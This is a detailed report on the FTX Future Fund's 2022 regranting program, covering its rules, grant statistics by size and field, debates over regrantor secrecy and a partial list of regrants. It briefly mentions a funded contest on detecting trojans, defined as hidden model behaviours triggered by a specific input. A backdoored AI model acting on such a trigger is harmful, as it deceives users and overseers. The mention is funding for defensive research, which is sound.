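# The FTX Future Fund Regranting Program: How Much It Gave and to Whom

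## How the regranting program was set up, February to April 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that operated from February to November 2022. Its regranting program let more than a hundred outside people recommend grants from budgets the fund assigned them. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that their recommendations had led to 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June 2022. Of these, 110 were below $50,000 each, while eleven of $500,000 or more made up about $23 million of the total.

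### The fund and its backers

The Future Fund opened to the public on 28 February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. This aim reflected longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of artificial intelligence, the prevention of catastrophic pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism.

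Most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder and chief executive of FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) says that at 20 he set out to "earn to give", making as much money as possible in order to donate it. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* lists Ellison as co-chief executive of the trading firm Alameda Research, Wang as FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Singh as its head of engineering. The same report put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $22.5 billion. He lost nearly all of it when FTX failed that November.

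Four people ran the fund. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with a similar outlook. The others were the philosopher William MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. The fund had no program officers, the specialists who each oversee one field at most large foundations.

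The small size of the staff relative to the fund's money largely explains the regranting program. The team's main goal for the year was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models", and it began with decentralized ones. Beckstead and colleagues explained at the launch that they could test such models quickly, that the models might produce many grants for little staff time, and that outsiders might see opportunities the staff would miss. If the tests went well, the fund would continue or expand them; if they failed, it would probably turn to models in which the funder itself gets projects started.

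### Three ways of giving

In its first months the fund gave money in three ways, which differed mainly in who found a project and who judged it.

The open call was a public application round that ran for three weeks, until 21 March. The fund published a long list of project ideas to prompt applicants, and received more than 1,700 applications. At least two people reviewed each one, and the fund consulted further experts on most of those it supported.

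The regranting program gave discretionary budgets to outside people, called regrantors, who found projects and judged their merits. Staff then checked their recommendations for possible harm. A second group, the grant recommenders, had no budgets but could propose grants on a streamlined form, and staff gave their proposals some deference.

The remaining grants were staff-led and went to projects that the fund's own employees found and thought worth supporting. Beckstead and colleagues did not regard these as a test of any new model. The team also planned to offer large prizes and recruit founders to start particular projects, but by June it was still preparing both.

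### From pilot to full program

The staff designed the core of the regranting program in early January 2022 and announced it alongside the fund on 28 February, when a first cohort of regrantors was already in place. Outsiders could apply by recommending at least one grant and filling in a short form, and anyone could nominate someone else.

leopold and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, described the people they wanted: those with expertise in the fund's areas, good judgment about people and projects, varied networks, and the drive to go out and get things started. They leaned towards candidates who lacked easy access to funds already, and warned that the list would not be a "who's who" of effective altruism. Many of the effective altruists they most admired, they expected, would get no budget at all.

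The fund fully launched the program in early April, with more than 100 regrantors as well as its grant recommenders. It set aside over $100 million for them to use during a six-month trial, matching the minimum the whole fund had promised to distribute that year. Participants could recommend grants up to that amount, but no one had committed to spending it.

The fund partly randomized who took part and in which role, to try out more than one version of the program and, as Beckstead later explained, to make selection fairer and lower the stakes of being left out. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, suggested that the fund could use this to test whether certain kinds of grantmaker make better grants, much as economists use the random assignment of judges to court cases to study how different judges decide. The fund would have needed to assess the results some years later, including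 what happened to the projects it had turned down.

The fund's own documents disagree on several details of scale:

- **Pilot:** the February announcement counts 21 people in the first cohort; the June update says 20.
- **Budgets:** in February the typical range was $250,000 to a few million dollars; by June the lower end was $100,000.
- **Grant recommenders:** the June update gives "more than 50" in its summary and "more than 60" further down.
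- **End of the trial:** the same update has it running until October in one passage and until the end of September in another.

Only the difference over budgets matters much for understanding the grants. The February figure was a forecast, written when the program had about twenty members. The June figure describes the budgets the fund had handed out, so it deserves more weight. The fund may have created the smaller budgets when it expanded the program in April, though neither document says so. The June update also says that more budgets were towards the lower end of the range than towards the top.

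### From recommendation to payment

One regrant shows how fast the procedure could be. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. The regrantor thought it was promising and wrote to Leach, proposing to fund full-time work on biosecurity policy. Leach soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The regrantor recommended the grant to the fund, which approved it within 24 hours, and Leach turned down the law firm. The $175,000 grant paid for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

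What happened inside the fund between a recommendation and a decision is known mostly from a post that Beckstead wrote in May 2022, when people in effective altruism were worrying aloud that the new money was going out too fast and with too little oversight. Some of them, Beckstead wrote, seemed to think the procedure was roughly "YOLO #sendit". According to Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, a typical grant passed through these steps:

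1. A staff member or a regrantor recommended it.
2. A staff member screened it for warning signs. Where necessary, colleagues then discussed legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other effective altruist funders, and harm to the health of the community.
3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
4. Another staff member endorsed it.
5. A final reviewer, working independently, signed it off.

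The review was narrower for regrants. Staff focused on avoiding harm and might offer suggestions, which the regrantor could ignore. They did not reassess whether the project was a good use of money. The stated policy was to "presumptively approve" recommendations that passed the screening. The February announcement also listed a legal check that each grant fit the foundation's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. Decisions usually came within 72 hours.

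Conflicts of interest were a sensitive issue because the program relied on personal connections. One commenter on the February announcement worried that a strict rule would forbid grants to people the regrantor knew, and said it would have blocked several of the commenter's own most promising grants. Aschenbrenner replied that regrantors could fund people they knew, and that a diverse network helped make a regrantor effective. Regrantors had to disclose any conflict, and the fund might refuse the grant because of it.

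After approving a grant, the fund arranged for the recipient to get the money, which the regrantor never held. A regrantor's "budget" was therefore an allowance for recommendations, which the fund could reject. It seems to have done so sparingly. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that screening had stopped a few harmful or inappropriate proposals, and conceded that they might also have missed some good ones by being cautious.

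The regrantor was responsible for everything else, including coming up with ideas, dealing with applicants and vouching for the quality of the work, but was not an employee and did not speak for the fund. This is consistent with the account of one grantee, Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass and received two grants totaling $33,000 in the summer of 2022. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, she recalls "some but not much oversight from FTX" and says that after her project ended, her regrantor let her redirect the remaining money to anything reasonable.

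### Pay and fresh budgets

The Future Fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grantmaking. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later chose to directly fund projects a regrantor had seeded. Neither the February announcement nor the June update gives a rate.

Paying regrantors by volume alone would have rewarded them simply for spending. The bonus for later support gave them a reason to pick projects that would still look good when the staff examined them closely. It also tied their income to the staff's taste, even though the program was meant to make up for the staff's blind spots. Beckstead says the team adjusted the pay structure between January and April as one of several measures to reduce the risk of harm, but does not say what changed.

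Regrantors who spent their first budget could get another if the fund wanted to see more of their grantmaking. By mid-June, a few very active regrantors had received a second budget, while more than half of all regrantors had made no grants. The 168 regrants therefore came from fewer than half of the more than one hundred regrantors, a figure that counts everyone with permission to recommend grants.

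### What the rules favored

In its February announcement, the Future Fund asked regrantors for four kinds of grant: those that would help start new projects, especially ones that could grow very large; bring in talented people and get them going; try kinds of work that longtermists had neglected; and use the regrantor's local knowledge, for instance by supporting someone in their network or offering a prize for solving a specific problem in their field.

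The fund also said it was "less likely to approve funding" for organizations that effective altruist donors already routinely supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things. It did not rule such grants out, and some established organizations got money from the Future Fund by another route. The Centre for Effective Altruism, for example, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its student groups, received its large grant through the fund's staff.

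These preferences help explain why so many regrants were small. A new project usually needs less than an institution with a payroll, and a person changing careers needs a salary or a stipend. By the end of June the program had made more than 30 grants for career changes and skill development, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 went to university students for summer research and study, mainly on AI safety. Small budgets also limited the size of grants. Someone with a $100,000 budget could not make a $500,000 grant from it, so the few very large regrants had to come from people with large budgets or from a special arrangement with the fund.

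### Why the regrantors stayed unnamed

On 4 March 2022, when a reader asked who the first 21 regrantors were, Aschenbrenner replied that the fund did not plan to publish the list "for now", and gave no reasons. Most of the arguments for and against publishing it come from readers of the June update, who discussed this in early July after a commenter called quinn asked for a list of regrantors sorted by subject, with email addresses.

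Jeff Kaufman guessed that publishing the list of regrantors would overwhelm them with requests. Kaufman pointed out that the program existed so that people could act on what they already knew, which was different from deputizing a hundred grantmakers to take applications. Ryan Carey worried that applicants could game a public list, and that a single regrantor might fund a harmful project on their own. An applicant who was refused could keep asking others on the list, so a project would need the approval of only the most lenient of a hundred regrantors. The fund's screening offered some protection, but only against harms that its staff could spot within a few days.

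A commenter named Gavin said regranting could be hard on the regrantors, because in a community where friendships and work overlap, any new acquaintance might be after money. A former grantmaker had told Gavin that they left the job partly because of flattery. Another commenter, Linch, doubted that this was clearly worse than what already happens when someone has prestige or jobs to offer.

Gavin also noted that private regrantors might favor their friends, would not be publicly accountable, and would give people a reason to spend time socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting one. He judged these arguments weaker than the case for secrecy. People without connections had been able to apply through the open call, but it had closed in March and the fund had no plans for another in the next few months. In October, Carson Jones asked whether applicants could approach regrantors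 at all, and suspected that they could not because the list of regrantors was unpublished.

Peter Wildeford had raised a related problem in a comment on Beckstead's post in May. He said outsiders could hardly criticize the fund's grantmaking, even when invited to, because much of it was still undisclosed. Bankman-Fried agreed. The fund partly addressed the complaint by publishing a database of some of its regrants with the June update. The public still couldn't check for favoritism, because regrantors disclosed their conflicts of interest to the fund and there was no public list of regrantors to compare with the recipients.

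As a compromise, Gavin suggested that regrantors post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, each with an application form. That would have let strangers apply without exposing regrantors to flattery, though it would have done little for accountability. The arguments for secrecy are fairly persuasive while a program is still giving out money, but much weaker once it has stopped, because people no longer have a reason to lobby the regrantors. Manifund, a funding platform that began its own regranting program in 2023, has from the start published each regrantor's name beside the grant and the reasons for it, so that outsiders can comment and regrantors can build a track record.

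## How regranting compared with the open call and staff-led grants by mid-June 2022

By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made nearly two-thirds of the Future Fund's grants with less than a quarter of its money. The fund's staff made only 25 grants outside the regranting program and open call, but these accounted for more than half the money. The shares and averages in this table are calculated from the totals for each stream that Beckstead and colleagues published in the June update. The counts include some investments.

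| Stream | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 64% | 23% | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26M or $27M | 26% | 20% | $385,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 10% | 55% | $2.9M |
| Whole fund | 262 | $132M | 100% | 100% | $504,000 |

The fund expected to make about $25 million in further grants soon, once it had settled some details. It excluded these grants from the totals and did not say which stream they belonged to.

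The grant counts add up exactly, here and in the fund's breakdowns by size and field, but the dollar amounts are often off by about $1 million. Most of these gaps come from rounding. For example, the three size bands for regrants add up to $32 million instead of $31 million.

The June update puts the open call at $26 million in its summary and $27 million further down. The higher figure is probably right. With $26 million, the three streams would add up to less than $131.5 million even if each had been rounded down as much as possible, so the total would have been reported as $131 million or less. The mean of $385,000 lies between the $377,000 and $391,000 that the two figures imply.

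### Small grants and large ones

The mean is a poor guide to the typical regrant, as the size bands show.

| Size of grant | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 ($2M) | 6 (under $1M) | 3 (under $1M) | 119 ($2M) |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 ($7M) | 49 ($12M) | 6 ($2M) | 102 ($20M) |
| $500,000 or more | 11 ($23M) | 14 ($15M) | 16 ($71M) | 41 ($109M) |

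The median regrant was under $50,000, since 110 of the 168 regrants were below that amount. The fund did not publish the exact median, and the size bands are too broad to calculate it, but those 110 grants averaged about $18,000. The eleven largest regrants averaged $2.1 million and raised the overall mean to $185,000. The other 157 averaged about $55,000.

The same exercise puts the median open-call grant between $50,000 and $500,000, and the median staff-led grant at $500,000 or more. The typical regrant was therefore much smaller than the typical grant from either of the other streams, and the gap between regrants and open-call grants was wider in medians than in means.

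Regranting also accounted for 110 of the fund's 119 smallest grants. One likely reason is that a full open-call review took a lot of work for a small grant, such as $5,000 for a student's summer research. A regrantor who already knew the student could decide with much less work.

Most regrants went to individuals and small projects, but about three-quarters of the money went to eleven grants of $500,000 or more. These totaled $23 million, compared with $15 million for the open call, which made more grants of that size. One regrant, $5 million to the AI research organization Ought, made up about a sixth of all the money regrantors moved.

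Staff-led giving was even more concentrated. Sixteen grants accounted for $71 million of its $73 million, and five of the largest came to about $46 million. The largest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which would use the money to make its own grants. Beckstead and colleagues described it as another experiment in regranting, through an institution instead of individuals. Counting it as regranting would raise the money the fund delegated to others from $31 million to $46 million, or about 35% of the total.

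### Which fields the money went to

The fund sorted its grants into eleven fields. These are the six in which regrantors spent the most, plus biosecurity, where they spent very little. "Epistemic institutions" was the fund's name for forecasting and other work meant to help society reason better.

| Field | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led | Whole fund | Regranting's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
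| Artificial intelligence | 60 ($11M) | 15 ($5M) | 1 ($5M) | 76 ($20M) | 55% |
| Effective altruism | 41 ($7M) | 10 ($3M) | 10 ($24M) | 61 ($34M) | 21% |
| Economic growth | 5 ($5M) | 1 (under $1M) | 3 ($2M) | 9 ($7M) | 71% |
| Epistemic institutions | 12 ($4M) | 9 ($3M) | 0 | 21 ($8M) | 50% |
| Empowering exceptional people | 10 ($3M) | 5 ($2M) | 3 ($5M) | 18 ($10M) | 30% |
| Values and reflective processes | 7 ($1M) | 3 (under $1M) | 3 ($2M) | 13 ($3M) | 33% |
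| Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe | 11 ($1M) | 16 ($12M) | 3 ($18M) | 30 ($30M) | 3% |

Rounding makes the percentages rough where the sums are small. For example, regranting's share of the economic growth money could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%.

Regrantors mattered most in AI, where they made 60 of the fund's 76 grants and supplied more than half the money. The $5 million grant to Ought was almost certainly counted as an AI regrant, since the fund described it as supporting alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and it is too large to have been counted under epistemic institutions. If so, the other 59 AI regrants totaled about $6 million, an average of roughly $100,000.

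In biosecurity, regrantors made eleven grants worth about $1 million, while staff made three worth $18 million, including a $10 million investment in trials of a Covid-19 vaccine. The open call spent more on biosecurity than on any other field. It was also the only field where Beckstead and colleagues thought the call had introduced them to new projects as well as they had hoped. Those projects included work on better protective equipment and on sterilizing pathogens.

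It is unclear why regrantors did so little in this field. Laboratory work and clinical trials cost more than a researcher's salary, which would explain the small sums, but regrantors also made only eleven grants. The fund may have chosen few regrantors who knew the field, though outsiders can't check this without a list of regrantors.

In effective altruism, regrantors made two-thirds of the grants but supplied only a fifth of the money, largely because staff gave about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The five regrants in economic growth totaled about $5 million, so at least one must have been about $1 million or more.

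### How much of the budget regrantors used

After about two and a half months of a six-month trial, or three and a half months counting the pilot, regrantors had used less than a third of the $100 million or more set aside for them. At that pace they would have used roughly $60 million to $75 million by the end, though another $5 million grant or two would have changed this projection noticeably. More than half of the regrantors had yet to make a grant, so the low spending did not mean that every regrantor was being careful.

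### How selective each stream was

The fund supported 69 of more than 1,700 open call applications, or 4%. Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten. A score of at least 4 meant funding was plausible; 43% of applications received one, and the fund supported 9% of those. A score of at least 6 meant the application deserved fairly close consideration; 20% received one, and the fund supported 18% of those.

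These percentages imply that about 60 of the 69 successful applications came from the top-scoring fifth. The fund rejected almost all applications with a low first score, but it also rejected more than four in five of those that reviewers had rated 6 or above.

The open call took so much work partly because staff spent much of their time arguing over borderline cases. They could quickly reject most applications, which had little to do with the fund's goals, and quickly approve the most obvious successes. The fund decided the large majority of applications within about two weeks, but about 12%, or roughly 200, took longer.

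The 4% figure is a poor measure of how demanding the fund was. Linch, commenting on Beckstead's post in May, pointed out that a funder's rejection rate depends heavily on who applies, and that a Walmart in Washington, DC, had reportedly rejected 97.4% of its job applicants in 2014. Applications clearly within the fund's areas of interest were accepted at a much higher rate than 4%, though Beckstead and colleagues did not give the rate.

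There is no equivalent figure for regranting, because the fund did not publish how many proposals it received. After FTX failed, Greg Colbourn gave a personal tally in the discussion of Deogin (2022), *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*. Colbourn reported being what the fund called a grant recommender, someone who could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund approved 11 of Colbourn's 21 proposals but only 32% of the money requested, so the proposals it refused were on average more than twice the size of those it approved.

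Colbourn assumed that people with their own budgets faced a lower bar, which fits the fund's policy of presumptively approving their recommendations. One person's record can't establish a rate for the program, but it does show that staff were sometimes selective about grants proposed from outside, at least when the proposer had no budget. Beckstead and colleagues did not make clear whether such grants count among the 168.

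### The fund's verdict

Beckstead and colleagues called regranting "the model we're currently most excited about" and guessed that it should continue in some form. They thought the regrants were about as good as their other grants, and that they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants. Harmful proposals and quarrels over who got a budget had been rarer than they feared. They saw encouraging signs that the program was launching good new projects and bringing in promising people, but said it was too early to tell.

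The Future Fund's staff were less positive about the open call, which they said had gone "somewhat worse than expected" despite a reasonable return. It took about twice as long as they had hoped. They had wanted technology founders from outside effective altruism to propose new projects, but few did. They had also asked for projects that could grow very large, by which they meant projects that would start small and expand once they were working, but they received requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars up front.

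The Future Fund said its staff-led grants, which took 55% of its money, had turned out much as it expected. It considered them good but hard to scale up, and thought the best ones were likely to find funding anyway. It found regranting more likely to reach projects that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but regranting received less than half as much money as staff-led grants.

Once they saw the regrants, Future Fund staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, measured by value, even without deferring much to the regrantor. But they had not heard of many of the projects, so they would not necessarily have made those grants without the program. The remaining 20%, about $6 million, is roughly what the fund spent because it trusted the regrantors' judgment.

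The 80% is a share of money, so it also mostly reflects the largest grants. Eighty percent of $31 million is about $25 million, and the eleven largest regrants came to $23 million. If staff liked all eleven, they could have had doubts about most of the money in the other 157 and still have reported the same figure. The claim that most regrants were new to the fund seems to be a count of grants, and the 110 small ones could make it true on their own. Beckstead and colleagues did say that some of the larger projects came from founders they hadn't known, so the discoveries were not all small. But the two findings may largely describe different grants, so together they don't show that the fund found $25 million worth of good projects it would have missed.

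The 80% agreement with staff may also partly reflect the program's design. In the discussion that Deogin started, Charlie Guthmann described being approached by a regrantor who seemed anxious to propose grants the staff would accept, and who was "basically just optimizing" for their approval. Guthmann acknowledged having spoken to only one regrantor, but the bonus for projects that the fund later supported gave regrantors a reason to do this. If many did, the high agreement would be weaker evidence that outsiders had independently found good projects.

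### Whose time counts

Beckstead and colleagues estimated that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Since the two gave out similar amounts, regranting must have taken less than about 60% of the open call's total staff time, and less than a quarter as much time per grant. The fund expected the gap to widen, because much of the time spent on regranting had gone into designing the program, which it wouldn't have to do again.

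Dominik Peters, commenting on the June update, asked whether the FTX Future Fund's efficiency comparisons included regrantors' hours. The update does not answer this, but its per-dollar figure refers explicitly to the team's own time. Leaving out their hours is a large omission because, under the fund's rules, regrantors did most of the work that staff and advisers did in the open call. Some of the time saved therefore came from moving work to regrantors, whom the fund paid but whose hours it did not count.

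Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be difficult in either case, because the open call probably took much more of applicants' time. If, for illustration, each of the 1,700 applications had taken only five hours to write, applicants would have spent 8,500 hours on them, or about four years of full-time work. Nearly all of that time went into applications that failed. As Cotton-Barratt noted, an applicant's hour should not count the same as a grantmaker's, but it should count for something. Regranting may well have taken less time overall, but the fund's figure shows only that it took less of the fund's staff time.

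Dollars are also an odd measure of what the time achieved, because a $5 million grant does not take a hundred times as long to review as a $50,000 one. Any grantmaking method that includes a few very large grants will therefore look efficient. Staff-led grantmaking might have outperformed both programs on this measure, but the fund published no estimate of the time it took.

### Whether it was a fair test

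Some readers thought the fund had judged the open call too quickly. A commenter called Locke_USA doubted that people outside effective altruism, many of them with full-time jobs, could work out a fundable idea in three weeks, and concluded that the disappointing response from founders should not change anyone's mind very much. Minh Nguyen, who had connections to both effective altruism and the cryptocurrency world, did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The call may have failed to attract outsiders more because it was short and poorly publicized than because it relied on open applications.

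The fund compared the streams by its own impressions, only a few months in, before most of the projects had produced anything. Parker Whitfill asked how it was measuring the effects of its grants and suggested methods besides studying the partly random choice of regrantors. If the fund used scores to decide on marginal applications, it could later compare projects that just passed the cutoff with those that just missed it, a method economists call regression discontinuity. It could also approve some borderline grants at random.

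Neither method would have been easy to apply to what the fund had already done. The open call scored applications, but most high-scoring ones were still rejected, so there was no sharp cutoff between funded and rejected applications. The randomization within the regranting program could have shown whether people did better with a budget than without one, but not whether regranting was better than an open call, because the fund never randomly assigned similar projects to one or the other.

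Beckstead and colleagues planned a more systematic review of the regrants for October, along with a standard method for estimating the cost-effectiveness of all their grants. FTX failed the following month, and no causal evaluation of the program seems to have appeared since. In explaining its own regranting program, Manifund repeats the Future Fund's view that regranting was the most promising model the fund tried, but adds no new evidence.

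The nearest thing to a later test is Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, which looks back at several of Manifund's grants, not the Future Fund's, and offers what he calls "low-confidence hot takes". One set of regrants gave $143,200 to the researchers who went on to found Timaeus, an AI safety organization. Richardson thought they would probably have found other funding, but that the regrants let them start several months sooner. If that is typical, much of the value of regranting comes from speed, which the number of grants and the amount spent do not measure.

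## Who received regrants, according to the July 2022 database

The Future Fund published the names of only some of the people and projects its regrantors supported. A copy of its public database dated 27 July 2022 lists 112 grants and investments, and the first 46 appear to be regrants. Those 46 total $14.46 million, with a median of $97,500 and a mean of about $314,000.

The 46 regrants in the copy make up 27% of all regrants and 47% of the money in the fund's mid-June totals. The copy includes 13 of the 110 regrants below $50,000, 28 of the 47 middle-sized ones, and five of the eleven of $500,000 or more. The six missing large regrants came to about $13.5 million, nearly as much as all 46 listed regrants combined.

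More than half of all regrants were below $50,000, but a typical regrant on the list is about $100,000, so the list is not a fair sample of regrant sizes. The small regrants on the list are also larger than the 97 small ones missing from it, averaging about $34,000 compared with roughly $16,000.

The fund disclosed a much larger share of its other giving. The remaining 66 entries total about $77 million, or roughly three-quarters of the money that had gone out through the open call and staff-led grants by mid-June. All these percentages assume that the fund had made every listed grant by then. If it made some of them in late June or July, the true percentages are lower.

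### Gaps and doubtful entries

Every entry is dated 27 July 2022, which is probably when someone copied the list, so the dates don't show when the fund approved each grant. The descriptions identify 45 of the 46 entries as regrants. The exception is $190,000 for the Confido Institute, which was building an app for making forecasts and expressing uncertainty. The only reason to count it as a regrant is that it appears in the middle of the others.

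The database is missing at least one regrant that the fund had already publicized. Beckstead and colleagues had named a $200,000 grant to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute for Squiggle, a programming language for probabilistic estimates. The database is also missing the two grants that Elizabeth describes in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, though they may have been made after it was copied.

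Sorting the listed regrants by subject gives a rough idea of where the money missing from the list went. The list includes nearly all of the roughly $4 million that regrantors had put into forecasting and other work on public reasoning, and about $7.5 million of the $11 million for AI. But it includes only about $1 million of the $7 million for effective altruism, and at most about $1.1 million of the $5 million for economic growth. Several of the six missing large regrants were probably in those last two fields.

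The totals here cover only the July copy of the list, and later versions exist. The fund updated its main grants page in September 2022, and the Internet Archive has a copy of the regrants page from 24 October, less than three weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of donations that drew on the archived Future Fund site in August 2026.

### The listed regrants by kind

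The fund did not label the entries by field, so this table groups them by their descriptions. Some could go in more than one row.

| Kind of recipient or project | Regrants | Money | Largest regrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | 1 | $5.00M | $5M |
| Forecasting and public reasoning | 6 | $3.97M | Swift Centre, $2M |
| AI safety research | 10 | $1.33M | Olle Häggström, $380,000 |
| Immigration policy | 2 | $1.08M | Federation of American Scientists, $1M |
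| Prizes and contests | 7 | $0.76M | Inverse scaling prize, $250,000 |
| AI safety courses and field-building | 4 | $0.68M | ML Safety Scholars, $490,000 |
| Effective altruist groups and services | 8 | $0.66M | Impact Markets, $215,000 |
| Biosecurity and emergency response | 3 | $0.48M | Braden Leach, $175,000 |
| Media | 3 | $0.42M | School of Thinking, $250,000 |
| Master's degrees | 2 | $0.08M | Chinmay Ingalagavi, $50,000 |

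Ought received $5 million, more than a third of the listed money, for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The fund hoped the project would also help with alignment by developing AI systems that people can supervise one step at a time. A person may be able to check each small step of a system's reasoning even when the final answer is too hard to check.

The grant to Ought is odd for this program because leopold and Beckstead had asked regrantors above all to start new things, and Ought was already building its product. The amount was also at or above the top of the usual budgets, and the database entry includes no explanation of how that was possible. Without Ought, the mean listed regrant falls from $314,000 to $210,000, while the median barely changes.

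### AI safety researchers

Several of the AI research grants each paid one person to work for a few months. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of research on AI safety, and David Xu received $50,000 for six. Andi Peng's $42,600 covered four months of salary and computing. Aaron Scher received $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley, and Kris Shrishak received $28,000 to study how cryptography might apply to AI safety.

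The three grants with a stated length work out to between about $8,000 and $12,500 a month, which is closer to a professional salary than a student stipend. Beckstead and colleagues said that the size of such grants depended on how long they lasted and how senior the person was.

The larger research grants mostly went through institutions or teams:

- Olle Häggström, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, received $380,000 for work on AI risk and on statistical arguments about existential risk, meaning threats that could destroy humanity or its prospects. The grant also covered outreach, supervision and policy work.
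- A team that included Aryeh Englander, Sammy Martin and a consulting firm received $272,000 to build a quantitative model of the risks from advanced AI and of what might reduce them.
- AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.
- ALTER, an Israeli organization, received $200,000 to employ a mathematician for between one and a half and three years. The mathematician would work with Vanessa Kosoy, who tries to put AI safety on a firmer footing using the mathematical theory of learning.

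The fund's programs overlapped in the case of ALTER, which received both a regrant and a separate $320,000 grant from outside the regranting program. The database lists the separate grant under the organization's full name, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. An organization could therefore already be known to the fund even if its project was new to a regrantor or needed money for something the staff had not considered.

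### Students and people changing careers

The largest AI training grant was up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and its safety problems. It had room for 100 students, so a full course would have cost about $4,900 a student. Apart Research received $95,000 to set up an organization that would share research ideas and bring new people into AI safety. The program also gave $60,000 for a six-week summer residency in Berkeley and $35,000 for a retreat on AI policy.

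The July copy of the database shows very little of the program's support for individual students. Its smallest regrant is $25,000, so it can't include any of the program's small grants for students' summer research. It lists only some of the larger grants for career changes and skill development. One of these gave Aidan O'Gara, an undergraduate, $46,000 for a salary, computing and a scholarship while he worked on the safety of language models.

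Two regrants paid for master's degrees. Chinmay Ingalagavi, whom the fund described as a talented science and technology student, received $50,000 to study at the London School of Economics. Tereza Flidrova received $32,000 to study architecture for a year, with the aim of designing shelters where people could survive a catastrophe.

These grants were probably the hardest for the staff to judge, because they often had to assess a person without a project. They were also the grants that another funder could most easily have made. In the discussion of the June update, Linch encouraged people who wanted to build their skills to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate effective altruist grantmaker. Linch argued that the fund had more capacity to evaluate such applications than many individual regrantors did, including a network of advisers. If Linch was right, regranting's main advantage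 here was finding people who would not have applied anywhere.

Some regrantors did find such people. One told the fund that their first grant had led someone from the startup world to found an effective altruist nonprofit. The fund chose which testimonials to publish, though, and quoted this one without naming the person or the nonprofit.

### Prizes and contests

Five of the seven contests were about AI. The largest, at $250,000, offered prizes for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Such tasks matter for safety because developers usually expect larger models to do better, and an exception may point to a flaw that more training will not fix.

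Another $155,000 supported a competition in the video game Minecraft, where entrants used human feedback to train AI systems. Regrantors gave $50,000 for detecting trojans, which are hidden changes in a model's behavior that appear only in response to a particular trigger, and $30,000 for papers on making computer vision harder to fool. The last AI grant provided $40,000 for two competitions for better public explanations of AI risk.

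The other two contests were on policy and on effective altruism itself. One regrant of $137,500 paid for essays on how US government agencies should count existential risks when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. The organizers hoped to influence a revision of the official guidance, Circular A-4. Although the Future Fund was itself an effective altruist funder, another $100,000 went to prizes for criticism of effective altruism, and Peter McLaughlin received $46,000 for six months of research on the same subject.

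When a regrant funded a prize, the fund's staff approved the regrantor's proposal, but the organizers ran the contest and the judges decided who got the money. The database doesn't list the winners, so even a complete list of regrants would not name everyone who received money from the program.

### Forecasting and Manifold's two applications

Forecasting received a far larger share of the money than of the listed grants. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting received $2 million to get started, with a paid director and a team of forecasters who would predict trends in charts from Our World in Data and explain their reasoning. Through its open call, the Future Fund had also given Good Judgment, an established forecasting organization, $300,000 to make predictions on ten Our World in Data charts. The two grants were not necessarily redundant, since the Swift Centre was supposed to concentrate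 on explanations, but the overlap makes it harder to see the larger grant as one the fund's staff would have missed without regrantors.

J. Peter Scoblic, an expert on nuclear risk, received $25,000 to write and answer forecasting questions about nuclear war. Public Editor got $500,000 to label misinformation and faulty reasoning in news articles, using volunteers' judgments and machine learning. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, received $250,000 to test and launch an online quiz meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

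Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events, is the best case for comparing regranting with the open call, because it went through both in March 2022. Its regrantor knew the company from reviewing an earlier application for the Long-Term Future Fund, and offered to lead its first investment round. The $1 million regrant was an investment in two parts. The first $250,000 would convert into shares at a company value of no more than $10 million, for a stake of about 2.5% or more. The other $750,000 depended on Manifold raising the same amount from other investors.

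That condition addressed one of the worries about letting a single outsider choose, because most of the money would go out only if other investors also thought the company was worth risking their own money on.

The same month, Manifold applied to the open call for $500,000 to let its users direct real donations to charity through prediction markets. The fund approved this as well, but took about eight weeks instead of the usual two. Manifold set up a nonprofit to receive the grant, and that nonprofit later became Manifund.

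### Biosecurity, and what the Leach grant shows

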